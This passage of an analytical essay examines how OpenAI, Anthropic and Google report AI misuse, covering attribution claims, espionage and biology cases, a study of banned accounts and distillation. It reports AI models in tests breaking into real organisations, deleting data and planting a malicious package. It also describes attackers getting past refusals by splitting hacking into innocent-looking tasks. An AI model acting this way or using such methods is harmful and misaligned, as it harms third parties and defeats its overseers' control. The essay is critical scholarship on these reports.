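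The wording is firmer in the summary than in the case study. At the top of its February report, OpenAI wrote that the account "revealed" a "meticulously-orchestrated strategy", but further down it wrote that "the available evidence suggests" one. Anthropic put GTG-20006 under the heading "Russian espionage" and elsewhere called it a "state espionage operator", but in the case study it described the attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" is a weaker claim, because the evidence might be consistent with other groups too. Readers with little time, including most legislators, will see the firmer version.

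Anthropic sometimes grades its confidence, but a grade may cover only part of an attribution. It had "low confidence" about whether a contractor for Chinese state security or the agency itself ran an operation that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. It described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without grading that claim. It had high confidence that a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood could be traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a country that seldom appears in American warnings about AI.

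The most novel technique in Google's report belonged to criminals, although much of the report is about states. The criminals had planned to attack many targets through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in a popular administration program. Google's "high confidence" in May was about their use of an AI model, not their identity. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not think the model was Gemini, but it inferred that they had used one from the code's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. These are reasonable clues, though a person could produce the first two. Google believes its discovery may have prevented the attack.

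### Old methods or a collapsed gap?

OpenAI's main finding has hardly changed since 2024. In October 2025, it wrote that hostile users were building AI into their existing ways of working, and that it had found "no evidence of new tactics". One group, whose targets included Taiwan's chip industry, used ChatGPT to fix code faster and to write phishing emails in several languages, but its signature blocks still contained implausible contact details. Fraudsters mostly used ChatGPT for translation. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

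The February report describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all the tweets from one prompt, follower count probably explains most of the difference, though six tweets are a small sample and their wording varied.

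Anthropic's September report, by contrast, says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. One of its main examples is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. Working alone with a team of AI agents, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters collective went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

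OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than these passages suggest. Both agree that the methods are old. Anthropic wrote of its own cases that "the attacks themselves are familiar", and none of them relied on an entirely novel technique. The companies disagree about how much it matters that these attacks now require fewer people. OpenAI called the gain "incremental efficiency", while Anthropic thinks it has changed the economics of attack, because agents make it worthwhile to attack targets that were once not worth anyone's time.

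The difference comes partly from the dates, since OpenAI's hacking cases are from 2025, when its users were mostly asking a chatbot for pieces of code, while many of Anthropic's are from 2026 and involve agents that ran for hours or days. It also depends on the subject, because Anthropic's account of propaganda is much like OpenAI's. In several cases Claude had joined an editorial process that was already running, and most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. A fake newspaper needs willing readers, whereas an agent can try thousands of stolen passwords without anyone's cooperation.

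Google's account moved closer to Anthropic's over three reports, though not steadily. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a new phase of abuse. In February it saw no breakthrough by government-backed groups, but in May it described a shift to "industrial-scale application". The May report also says that hostile users, like other users, most often ask for help with research and troubleshooting. "Industrial-scale" is a good description of some of the evidence, such as a group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws, but it fits the rest only loosely.

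The word "collapsed" is also stronger than Anthropic's evidence supports. Nobody measured how many people comparable operations needed before, so it is an informed guess that they would have required teams. Because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, they can show that some individuals now work at a scale that used to require a team, but not how many do or how often others try and fail.

If the gap has collapsed, attribution becomes harder. Anthropic accepts this, writing that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind a hacking operation. But in a later case, about a Chinese user who researched American microwave weapons, it inferred "state-grade tradecraft" from the breadth and sophistication of the research. Hacking and intelligence analysis are different skills, which could justify treating the cases differently. However, Claude helped with the research,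 and if it lets one activist do the work of a team, it should also let one analyst produce work that looks like an agency's.

### The Russian espionage case

GTG-20006 is the best case for examining what AI added to an already capable group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of military drones. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It broke into at least three firms that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers in order to reach people it could not reach directly.

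Defenders usually slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools. Once an antivirus company can detect a piece of malware, its makers have to write a new version, which takes time. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detections and rebuild any tool that security products caught until it was no longer detected. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions, although they still decided whom to target.

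Anthropic concluded from this that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders". Two sentences later, it wrote that capable attackers can "at least in theory" now outpace the people who write the detections. Its evidence supports only the theoretical claim, since defenders can also use AI to write detections and can look for suspicious behaviour instead of familiar files. Anthropic published technical indicators for the case, and Microsoft had described the same hotel method in July 2026, so outsiders can check part of the account.

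The case also complicates the idea that the gap between such groups and individuals has collapsed. The group had tools for attacking Windows computers, iPhones and Android phones, an interest in one country's war effort, and the patience to go through a hotel's Wi-Fi supplier. The lone activist had little of this. AI may have made both more capable, but the gap could collapse only if the activist gained more. Anthropic reports large gains for both but doesn't compare them.

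### Biological research

The biology cases are the most alarming and most carefully qualified part of the report. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, described the people involved as working scientists, and did not assert that they intended harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later arranged to send sensitive questions to more permissive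 models from other developers.

A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this person to Claude's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical", although it included study design. In a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, which can be a step towards a vaccine. The last two cases concern venoms and toxins, with mostly medical aims.

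These researchers look suspicious largely because they hid their location and, in several cases, used resellers to get access. Anyone in a blocked country who wants to use Claude has to do something similar. An innocent virologist there is almost as likely to evade the block as a weapons scientist, so the evasion is weak evidence. The military institute is better evidence, and so is a researcher's instruction to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports, though scientists also keep secrets from rivals.

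Anthropic argues that open malice is a mark of amateurs and that capable programmes hide their purpose, sometimes even from their own staff, as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did with thousands of scientists. The precedent is real, but if a hidden programme would produce harmless-looking work, no conversation with Claude could clear a researcher of suspicion. Readers therefore have reason to be careful about treating a lack of apparent bad intent as further evidence of it.

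Anthropic can't tell a user's intent from the text, so it recommends offering its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes that check who the user is. That would make sense even if all five researchers were innocent, since the next one might not be. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

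### One paragraph, sentence by sentence

Only the biology cases come near the danger to survival that the Copenhagen School looked for. The referent object in OpenAI's October report, "democratic AI", is large, but the report's surveillance cases are smaller. In one, a user asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and flag Uyghurs deemed high-risk. This would be serious for the people flagged, but OpenAI described the activity as individual use and could not confirm that any agency had adopted the tool. None of the four reports calls for emergency powers. A report's timing may still give it an official audience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* noted that Google's February report came out just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders.

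To see how threat-based and risk-based framing mix in practice, take the paragraph in which Anthropic sums up the biology cases. It has four sentences. Under the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used, one might code them like this:

1. The cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats from Claude's help, but of dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Threat-based, because it names an adversary that acts deliberately.
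2. The filters work well in the areas they were built for, but a growing range of other content is valuable to good and bad users alike. Risk-based, because it describes a condition that could lead to harm.
3. Safe access will require checks on accounts and institutions, and some retention of data. Risk-based, because these are precautions of an ordinary kind.
4. Anthropic considers these measures necessary and is encouraged that other developers have taken similar steps. Neutral, or at most mildly risk-based.

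Careful readers could easily disagree about how to code the opening sentence. Urgency is one mark of threat-based framing, and the sentence begins by denying it, so a reader who gives that denial full weight would code the sentence as risk-based. The sentence on checks is also open to dispute. Suppliers of dangerous chemicals routinely check their customers, which suggests a risk-based reading, but if "legitimacy" depends partly on which state a laboratory belongs to, the check is a measure against an adversary. Depending on how a reader codes these two sentences, the paragraph contains two threat-based sentences, one, or none.

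The disagreement comes from the report's wording, not from the facts of the cases. One sentence contains both a denial and an accusation, and whoever cites the report next chooses which to quote. "AI company denies imminent biological threat" and "State-linked scientists evade AI safeguards" would both be accurate headlines.

### When the intruder is the company's own model

Anthropic has also described break-ins that no outsider ordered. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had "gained unauthorized access" to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, attributed this to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation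 environment". In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

Some of the models' actions resembled those described in threat reports. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of ready-made Python code, and 15 systems installed it. The model then got into a security vendor's database.

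For that last step, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems", whereas it wrote that GTG-20006 "stole credentials" when the group breached a North African government's network. But the 15 systems leaked nothing until they had installed the model's package. The analysis is blunter elsewhere, referring to attacks, a malicious package and harmful actions, and calling the incidents serious. Its main diagnoses, however, are "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which are faults of judgement, and it notes that the models never tried to hide what they had done.

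The facts explain much of the difference in wording. The Russian group chose its victims and wanted their secrets. Claude was carrying out an exercise people had set it, in an environment it should not have been able to leave, and nobody wanted the stolen data, so "espionage" would be the wrong word. Anthropic also knows far more about its own models than about a Russian operator, so it can diagnose their behaviour more precisely. It reran Mythos 5 from the middle of the incident with the evidence changed, and found that clearer signs of a real target did not meaningfully change its behaviour until they were unambiguous.

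How Anthropic assigned blame explains some of the remaining difference. In July it largely accepted its models' claims that they had believed the internet was a simulation, and called the incidents "closer to operational failures". In September, to its credit, it withdrew this and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anthropic gave the scientists in the biology cases less initial trust. It gave some weight to their stated medical or protective aims, but warned that such aims might be a cover.

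The split between two kinds of publication matters more than the choice of verbs. In the hacking section of its threat report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This doesn't contradict the existence of Mythos 5's malicious package, because the threat report covers misuse by outsiders and the package was the model's own doing during a test. Someone who read only the threat report would think the strongest models had caused almost no trouble.

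Anthropic names no enemy in its assessment of the break-ins, and its argument is risk-based almost throughout, yet it makes a larger political request there than in the threat report. In the threat report, it asks for verified users, better guarded accounts and cooperation between companies. In the assessment, it says the incidents are one reason it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which would constrain every leading developer, including Anthropic.

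## How strong is the evidence behind the reports?

Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 to learn why it had attacked real systems, but nobody can run that kind of test on outsiders such as a team of Russian hackers. A report on outsiders therefore rests on the company's logs, what its analysts infer from those logs, and whatever other people can check.

### What a sound assessment needs

American intelligence agencies have written rules for judging what hostile groups did from partial evidence that readers can't see. The rules don't bind companies, but they suit threat reports fairly well because the work is similar. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. After the search for the weapons failed, Congress passed a law in 2004 under which agencies' work is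 graded partly on how well it expresses uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is also numbered 203.

The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95. Confidence is how good the grounds for the judgement are. An analyst can estimate a 50 per cent chance of heads for a newly minted coin with high confidence. The same estimate may still be the best one for a stranger's coin, but confidence in it should be low. Analysts have to explain both likelihood and confidence. They must also describe their sources, separate what they observed from what they assumed, consider other explanations, say when a judgement has changed and keep advocacy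 out of the analysis.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015) that attributing a hack is a matter of degree. They distinguished between how an intrusion worked, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. An AI company that holds the intruders' prompts is very well placed to explain how the intrusion worked, but much less well placed to identify who was responsible.

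Reports on AI misuse also need three things that the directive doesn't specify. They need to include traces that outsiders can look for in their own records. Their counts need a denominator, since 30 alarming accounts out of 50 would be a far higher rate than 30 out of a million. Claims about uplift need a comparison with what the same people could have done without AI, including with ordinary automated tools. This comparison is the hardest to supply because nobody can observe the same attack both with and without AI.

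### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a good report to test against these standards because it makes a large claim and many experts have criticised it in detail. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

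The operators had built software that divided an intrusion into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude surveyed networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

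It's not clear what Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures. In the full report, it is the AI's share of "tactical operations", though Anthropic also puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, the AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". The full report includes working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied between 1 and 14 per cent of the working time in these examples, roughly in line with Anthropic's estimate.

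But time is a poor measure of how much the people mattered, and the examples leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part of the whole system. People built it, so if that work is counted, the human share of the campaign must be larger than 10 to 20 per cent, although the group could reuse the framework on one target after another.

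Anthropic's main evidence of autonomy was speed. It wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model", since no person can make several requests a second. The speed does prove that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how much of the judgement was Claude's, because the framework also tracked the attack and managed the transitions between its phases, which ordinary code can do. The summary first gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The full report had it right, but the summary was written for a general audience, and the error exaggerated its most striking number by a factor of several hundred.

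To its credit, Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic treated this as an obstacle for the hackers, who had to check everything, but it's also an obstacle for investigators, because the logs are full of Claude's own accounts of what it had achieved. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the handful of intrusions, which suggests that it didn't take Claude's word for them, but it didn't say how it validated them. It also acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. In the same sentence, however, it judged that the case probably reflected how frontier models in general behave, which a single company's logs can't support.

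### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether they were among the victims. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public.

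This is a reasonable answer for defenders who received the indicators privately. Publishing indicators also shows intruders which of their tools to replace. But sceptics who did not receive them still had nothing to test, whereas Mandiant had published more than 3,000 indicators in 2013. Anthropic has since moved some way towards Mandiant's practice by publishing indicators for the Russian group GTG-20006 in September 2026.

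Anthropic agreed with Beaumont that the tools were ordinary, but considered this the main lesson because it meant that the group's strength came from coordinating common tools, not inventing new ones. Both views can be right, because good detection software may recognise each tool, while a group that can try them on 30 targets at once has more chances of finding one without such software. Murray gave the low success rate as a reason to be less impressed, but this reason is weaker because nobody knows how often human teams fail against similar targets.

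Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that nobody outside knew "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which standard tools could have handled. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten. That estimate of uplift compares the operation with human labour, not with the conventional automation Easterly was asking about. A few skilled people with good scripts might also have replaced several colleagues.

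Others doubted that Claude would have cooperated. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler asked why attackers would get more compliance from these models than other users do. Murray asked Claude Code for a hacking program and it refused. The attackers hadn't asked so openly, though, and splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks could easily explain the difference. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Card and LeCun were questioning motives, and a company with a motive to publicise an attack may still have logs that prove it happened.

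The attribution was the weakest part. The full report states as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the summary gives this as an assessment made with "high confidence". Neither gives the grounds for the attribution, an omission the directive was meant to prevent. SC Media noted that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution at that point, but fairly added that this didn't make it wrong. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied involvement when asked, though it would presumably have done so whether or not it was involved.

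Klein gave CyberScoop some of the missing evidence. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence because, even if they were in Beijing time, Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same time. The holiday is better evidence because it has fewer rival explanations, but it suggests where the operators live or whom they want to resemble, not who pays them. The overlaps with known groups could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't examine them, and Klein said there was more he couldn't disclose.

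Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested instead that the Chinese state hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do, because she thought it odd for them to use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. Anthropic should have discussed this sort of alternative. Later reports make it less persuasive, because they describe other users with links to the Chinese state, including a municipal police unit, who used American models for sensitive work and don't seem to have wanted to be noticed. The appeal of American models may simply have been that they were good and easy to get.

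### What later evidence added

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, has given the campaign its own entry. The entry lists more than two dozen techniques, but nearly every line cites the same source. It therefore shows how MITRE classified the campaign, but not that anyone else saw it. MITRE also attributes the campaign more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus" group.

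Anthropic's wording has also changed. It called the operation "state-sponsored" in June 2026 and a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September. Under the directive, analysts have to explain such a change. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the evidence got weaker or an editor preferred a more careful word.

The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that a model can carry out most of an intrusion. Anthropic wrote in September that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and GTG-20006 is a detailed example with public traces. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests also support the claim, since no hacker was steering those models. But the models were newer, so the break-ins don't show how much Claude did in 2025. Later evidence has greatly weakened doubts about whether such an attack was possible, while doubts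 about who GTG-1002 were, and how much they gained from Claude, are about as strong as they were in November 2025.

### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's study of banned accounts comes closer to showing how common something is, which a single case can't do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each of the 832 accounts had done between March 2025 and March 2026, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations. They found that 560 accounts (67.3 per cent) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

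Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the harm that followed or could have followed. They add these factors instead of multiplying them as traditional formulas do, so a zero on one factor doesn't make the whole score zero. Someone who clearly wants to do harm and builds working malware gets a substantial score even if nobody has found a victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but, as they acknowledge, the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

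The best-known result is that 33.5 per cent of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 per cent in the second, a rise by a factor of about 1.7. The full study takes this as a sign that attackers' actions "carry higher risk". A shorter version, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is slightly more cautious and reports "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. The cautious wording is better because the figures could also have other explanations.

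The 832 accounts cover only people whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude, so they leave out attackers who used other models, used none, or went undetected. Guru and colleagues then kept only the accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour heavy users over those who made a single harmful request. The 67.3 per cent figure therefore applies only to this selected group. If Anthropic's filters are especially good at detecting malware, malware writers will be more common in the group than among misusers generally.

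The same problem affects the trend. Suppose that 900 accounts misuse a model in each half of the year, 300 of them higher-risk and 600 lower-risk, and that the attackers don't change. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each group. It then improves its filters for the most dangerous activity and catches 50% of the higher-risk accounts in the second half, but still 20% of the others.

| | Higher-risk accounts | Lower-risk accounts | Higher-risk share |
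|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the model in each half | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Banned in the first half | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Banned in the second half | 150 | 120 | 56% |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's result almost exactly with no change in the threat. More generally, let H and L be the numbers of higher-risk and lower-risk accounts, and let h and l be the chances of catching one of each. Then

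(higher-risk bans) / (lower-risk bans) = (H / L) × (h / l)

In Anthropic's data, the ratio on the left rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. Detection alone could explain this only if the chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to that of catching a lower-risk one, had grown by a factor of about 2.5. That's a lot for six months, though detection could easily explain part of the rise. An improvement that raised both chances by the same proportion would leave the share of higher-risk accounts unchanged, and one that stopped dangerous users before they had done much could lower it.

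Some evidence suggests that detection did change in the relevant way. The second half of the study began around the time Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, after which the company improved its cyber filters and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection "may have contributed" to the rise but don't estimate by how much.

They point to a shift in what the accounts were doing as evidence that the rise is real. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised network went up by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while developing tools went down by 12 per cent. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so users weren't just doing more of everything. The shift fits their explanation, but it would also fit if the filters had become better at noticing activity inside networks.

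Even small shifts like these can considerably change the share of scores above a cut-off when many scores lie close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an assumption, since the study gives only the average of 46.8), a rise of about six points in the average would produce the whole jump from a third to more than half. Claude also improved during the year, and the score includes the model's contribution, so the same request could score higher in March 2026 than a year before. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the improved model rather than from different attackers.

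Anthropic could settle much of this without identifying anyone. It could run the early 2025 filters on the later data and count how many higher-risk accounts they would have caught. It could also publish how many accounts it banned in each period and how many it left out of the study.

### What commercial reports leave out

Security firms have published threat reports for much longer than AI companies. In *A tale of two cybers*, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ron Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined which attacks these reports leave out. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They theorized that firms use free reports to advertise paid services, and so prefer to cover unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble paying customers. Firms would then tend to leave out attacks on activists, journalists and charities,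 who have little money and against whom simple methods often work.

Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (about 4 per cent) made it their main subject. When firms attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Eight of the commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware. Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group that Deibert directs, found infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

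The 13 per cent doesn't prove bias by itself, because the reports would be accurate if 13 per cent of attacks were against civil society. A case study of APT28, a group that works for Russian military intelligence, provides a better benchmark. Citizen Lab found that 21 per cent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, almost as many as the 24 per cent in government. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Maschmeyer and colleagues admit that independent centres are also biased, since they look for attacks on civil society. They also describe their numbers as only a hoop test, which leaves other explanations possible, such as that China, Russia and Iran do carry out most attacks on civil society.

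A simpler explanation is that firms write about what they know. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that if society finds this insufficient, publicly funded bodies should fill the gap. That would be a good idea, but it wouldn't make the existing reports more representative.

AI companies don't repeat this pattern exactly. Dissidents are prominent in OpenAI's reports, and Anthropic traced one campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. One likely reason is that an AI company finds cases among its own users, whoever their victims are, while a security firm mostly finds them on its customers' machines. But AI companies share the preference for novelty, so they may never report a familiar kind of fraud, even if it ruins a thousand pensioners. They also can't see when a government spies on its critics with a model running on its own computers,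 because that use doesn't appear in the developer's logs.

### What outsiders can confirm

Few reports would meet all these standards. The Council on Foreign Relations has pointed out that states have no monopoly on intelligence about hacking, because private firms collect so much of it. But an AI company has a near-monopoly on intelligence about activity within its own service, so the alternative to an imperfect company report is often no report. Readers can more practically ask which parts of a report outsiders can check, and the Russian hotel campaign illustrates this better than GTG-1002 does.

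Traces of GTG-20006 were public before Anthropic wrote about it. On 23 July 2026, the security firm ReliaQuest described hackers who took over Wi-Fi systems at hotels and conference centres and sent guests to fake Microsoft login pages. Four days later, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed on a warning about such attacks in *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), which mentioned several American cities and places in India and Saudi Arabia. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) reported on the same campaign, which it called CaptiveCrunch, and attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic published its account in September.

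Microsoft's report meets several of the standards that the November 2025 report missed. It lists four web domains, six internet addresses and two file signatures, with the date each first appeared. Its reasons for the attribution include similar tools, victims and ways of stealing email. Microsoft also explains why it attributed the operation to Midnight Blizzard rather than Forest Blizzard, another Russian group that had run a comparable operation, which Microsoft disclosed in April.

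The two accounts match in detail. Both describe the hotel networks, fake software updates and malware that stops a computer from receiving new virus definitions. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found an implant that disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service". The two companies were very likely looking at the same group.

The companies weren't working separately, though. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and Anthropic referred to public reporting in its own attribution. If Microsoft relied partly on Anthropic's data and Anthropic partly on Microsoft's conclusion, their agreement about who was responsible is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. ReliaQuest's earlier report is better evidence that the hotel attacks happened, but it differed on their purpose. ReliaQuest thought the hackers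 wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, while Anthropic, which had seen some of the group's planning, found a particular interest in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. That interest would have been very hard for an outsider to tell from the fake login pages alone.

The outside evidence is weakest on the role of AI. Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations. The main evidence others can inspect is a script with unusually thorough comments, from which Microsoft concluded only that the author "might have" had help from AI. Anthropic makes the much larger claim that AI agents rebuilt the group's tools whenever security products detected them. File signatures can show that a tool changed, but not whether a person or a model changed it. An outside reviewer could settle that by reading the logs in confidence.

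## Why is copying a model's outputs called an attack, and how much does it matter?

A laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers breaks a contract and may take customers from Anthropic, but it has no victims outside the company, unlike the hackers in Anthropic's reports, whose victims included ministries and drone makers. Calling this a threat to a nation therefore requires several more steps of argument. American companies and officials made that argument between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, in increasingly harsh language.

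### From "inappropriate" to "attack"

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 at what DeepSeek said was a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had built its model by distillation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI, which held the logs, said more cautiously that it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*). But it also treated the matter as more than a private dispute, saying that Chinese groups were trying to replicate "advanced U.S. AI models" and that it would keep working closely with the American government.

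On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defences. Free-riding, or benefiting from something without paying a fair share of its cost, is a commercial complaint. A day later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies presented the accusation as one of theft in the title of a policy brief, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The brief also covered the use of DeepSeek by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and called for more protection against theft "intended to fuel the PLA's growth".

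Google was using the term "distillation attack" that month, and on 23 February Anthropic used it in the title of *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By April the term had reached Congress. Yusuf Mahmood applied it retroactively in written testimony to the same House committee, stating that DeepSeek had carried out "the first highly publicized distillation attack" to create R1. He stated as fact, under a military-sounding name, what OpenAI had said only "may have" happened, although nobody had published proof of how much R1 owed to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a sister model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error without worked examples, but that doesn't rule out distillation in R1, whose training did include them.

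Computer security researchers use "attack" for almost any method of making a system do what its designers meant to prevent, including methods that hurt nobody. The word is unremarkable among engineers, but in a congressional hearing about China it suggests an act by a hostile state, and few listeners will know that it began as a technical term.

Later definitions tried to say what makes some distillation wrong. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as extracting capabilities at scale, through unauthorized access to American systems, to build models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction. Because the definition requires a foreign adversary, it would not cover an American company that did the same thing to an American rival.

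### Anthropic's argument in February

Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's argument from these figures to American chip policy has six steps, which rest on very different kinds of support.

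| Step | Support in the post | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
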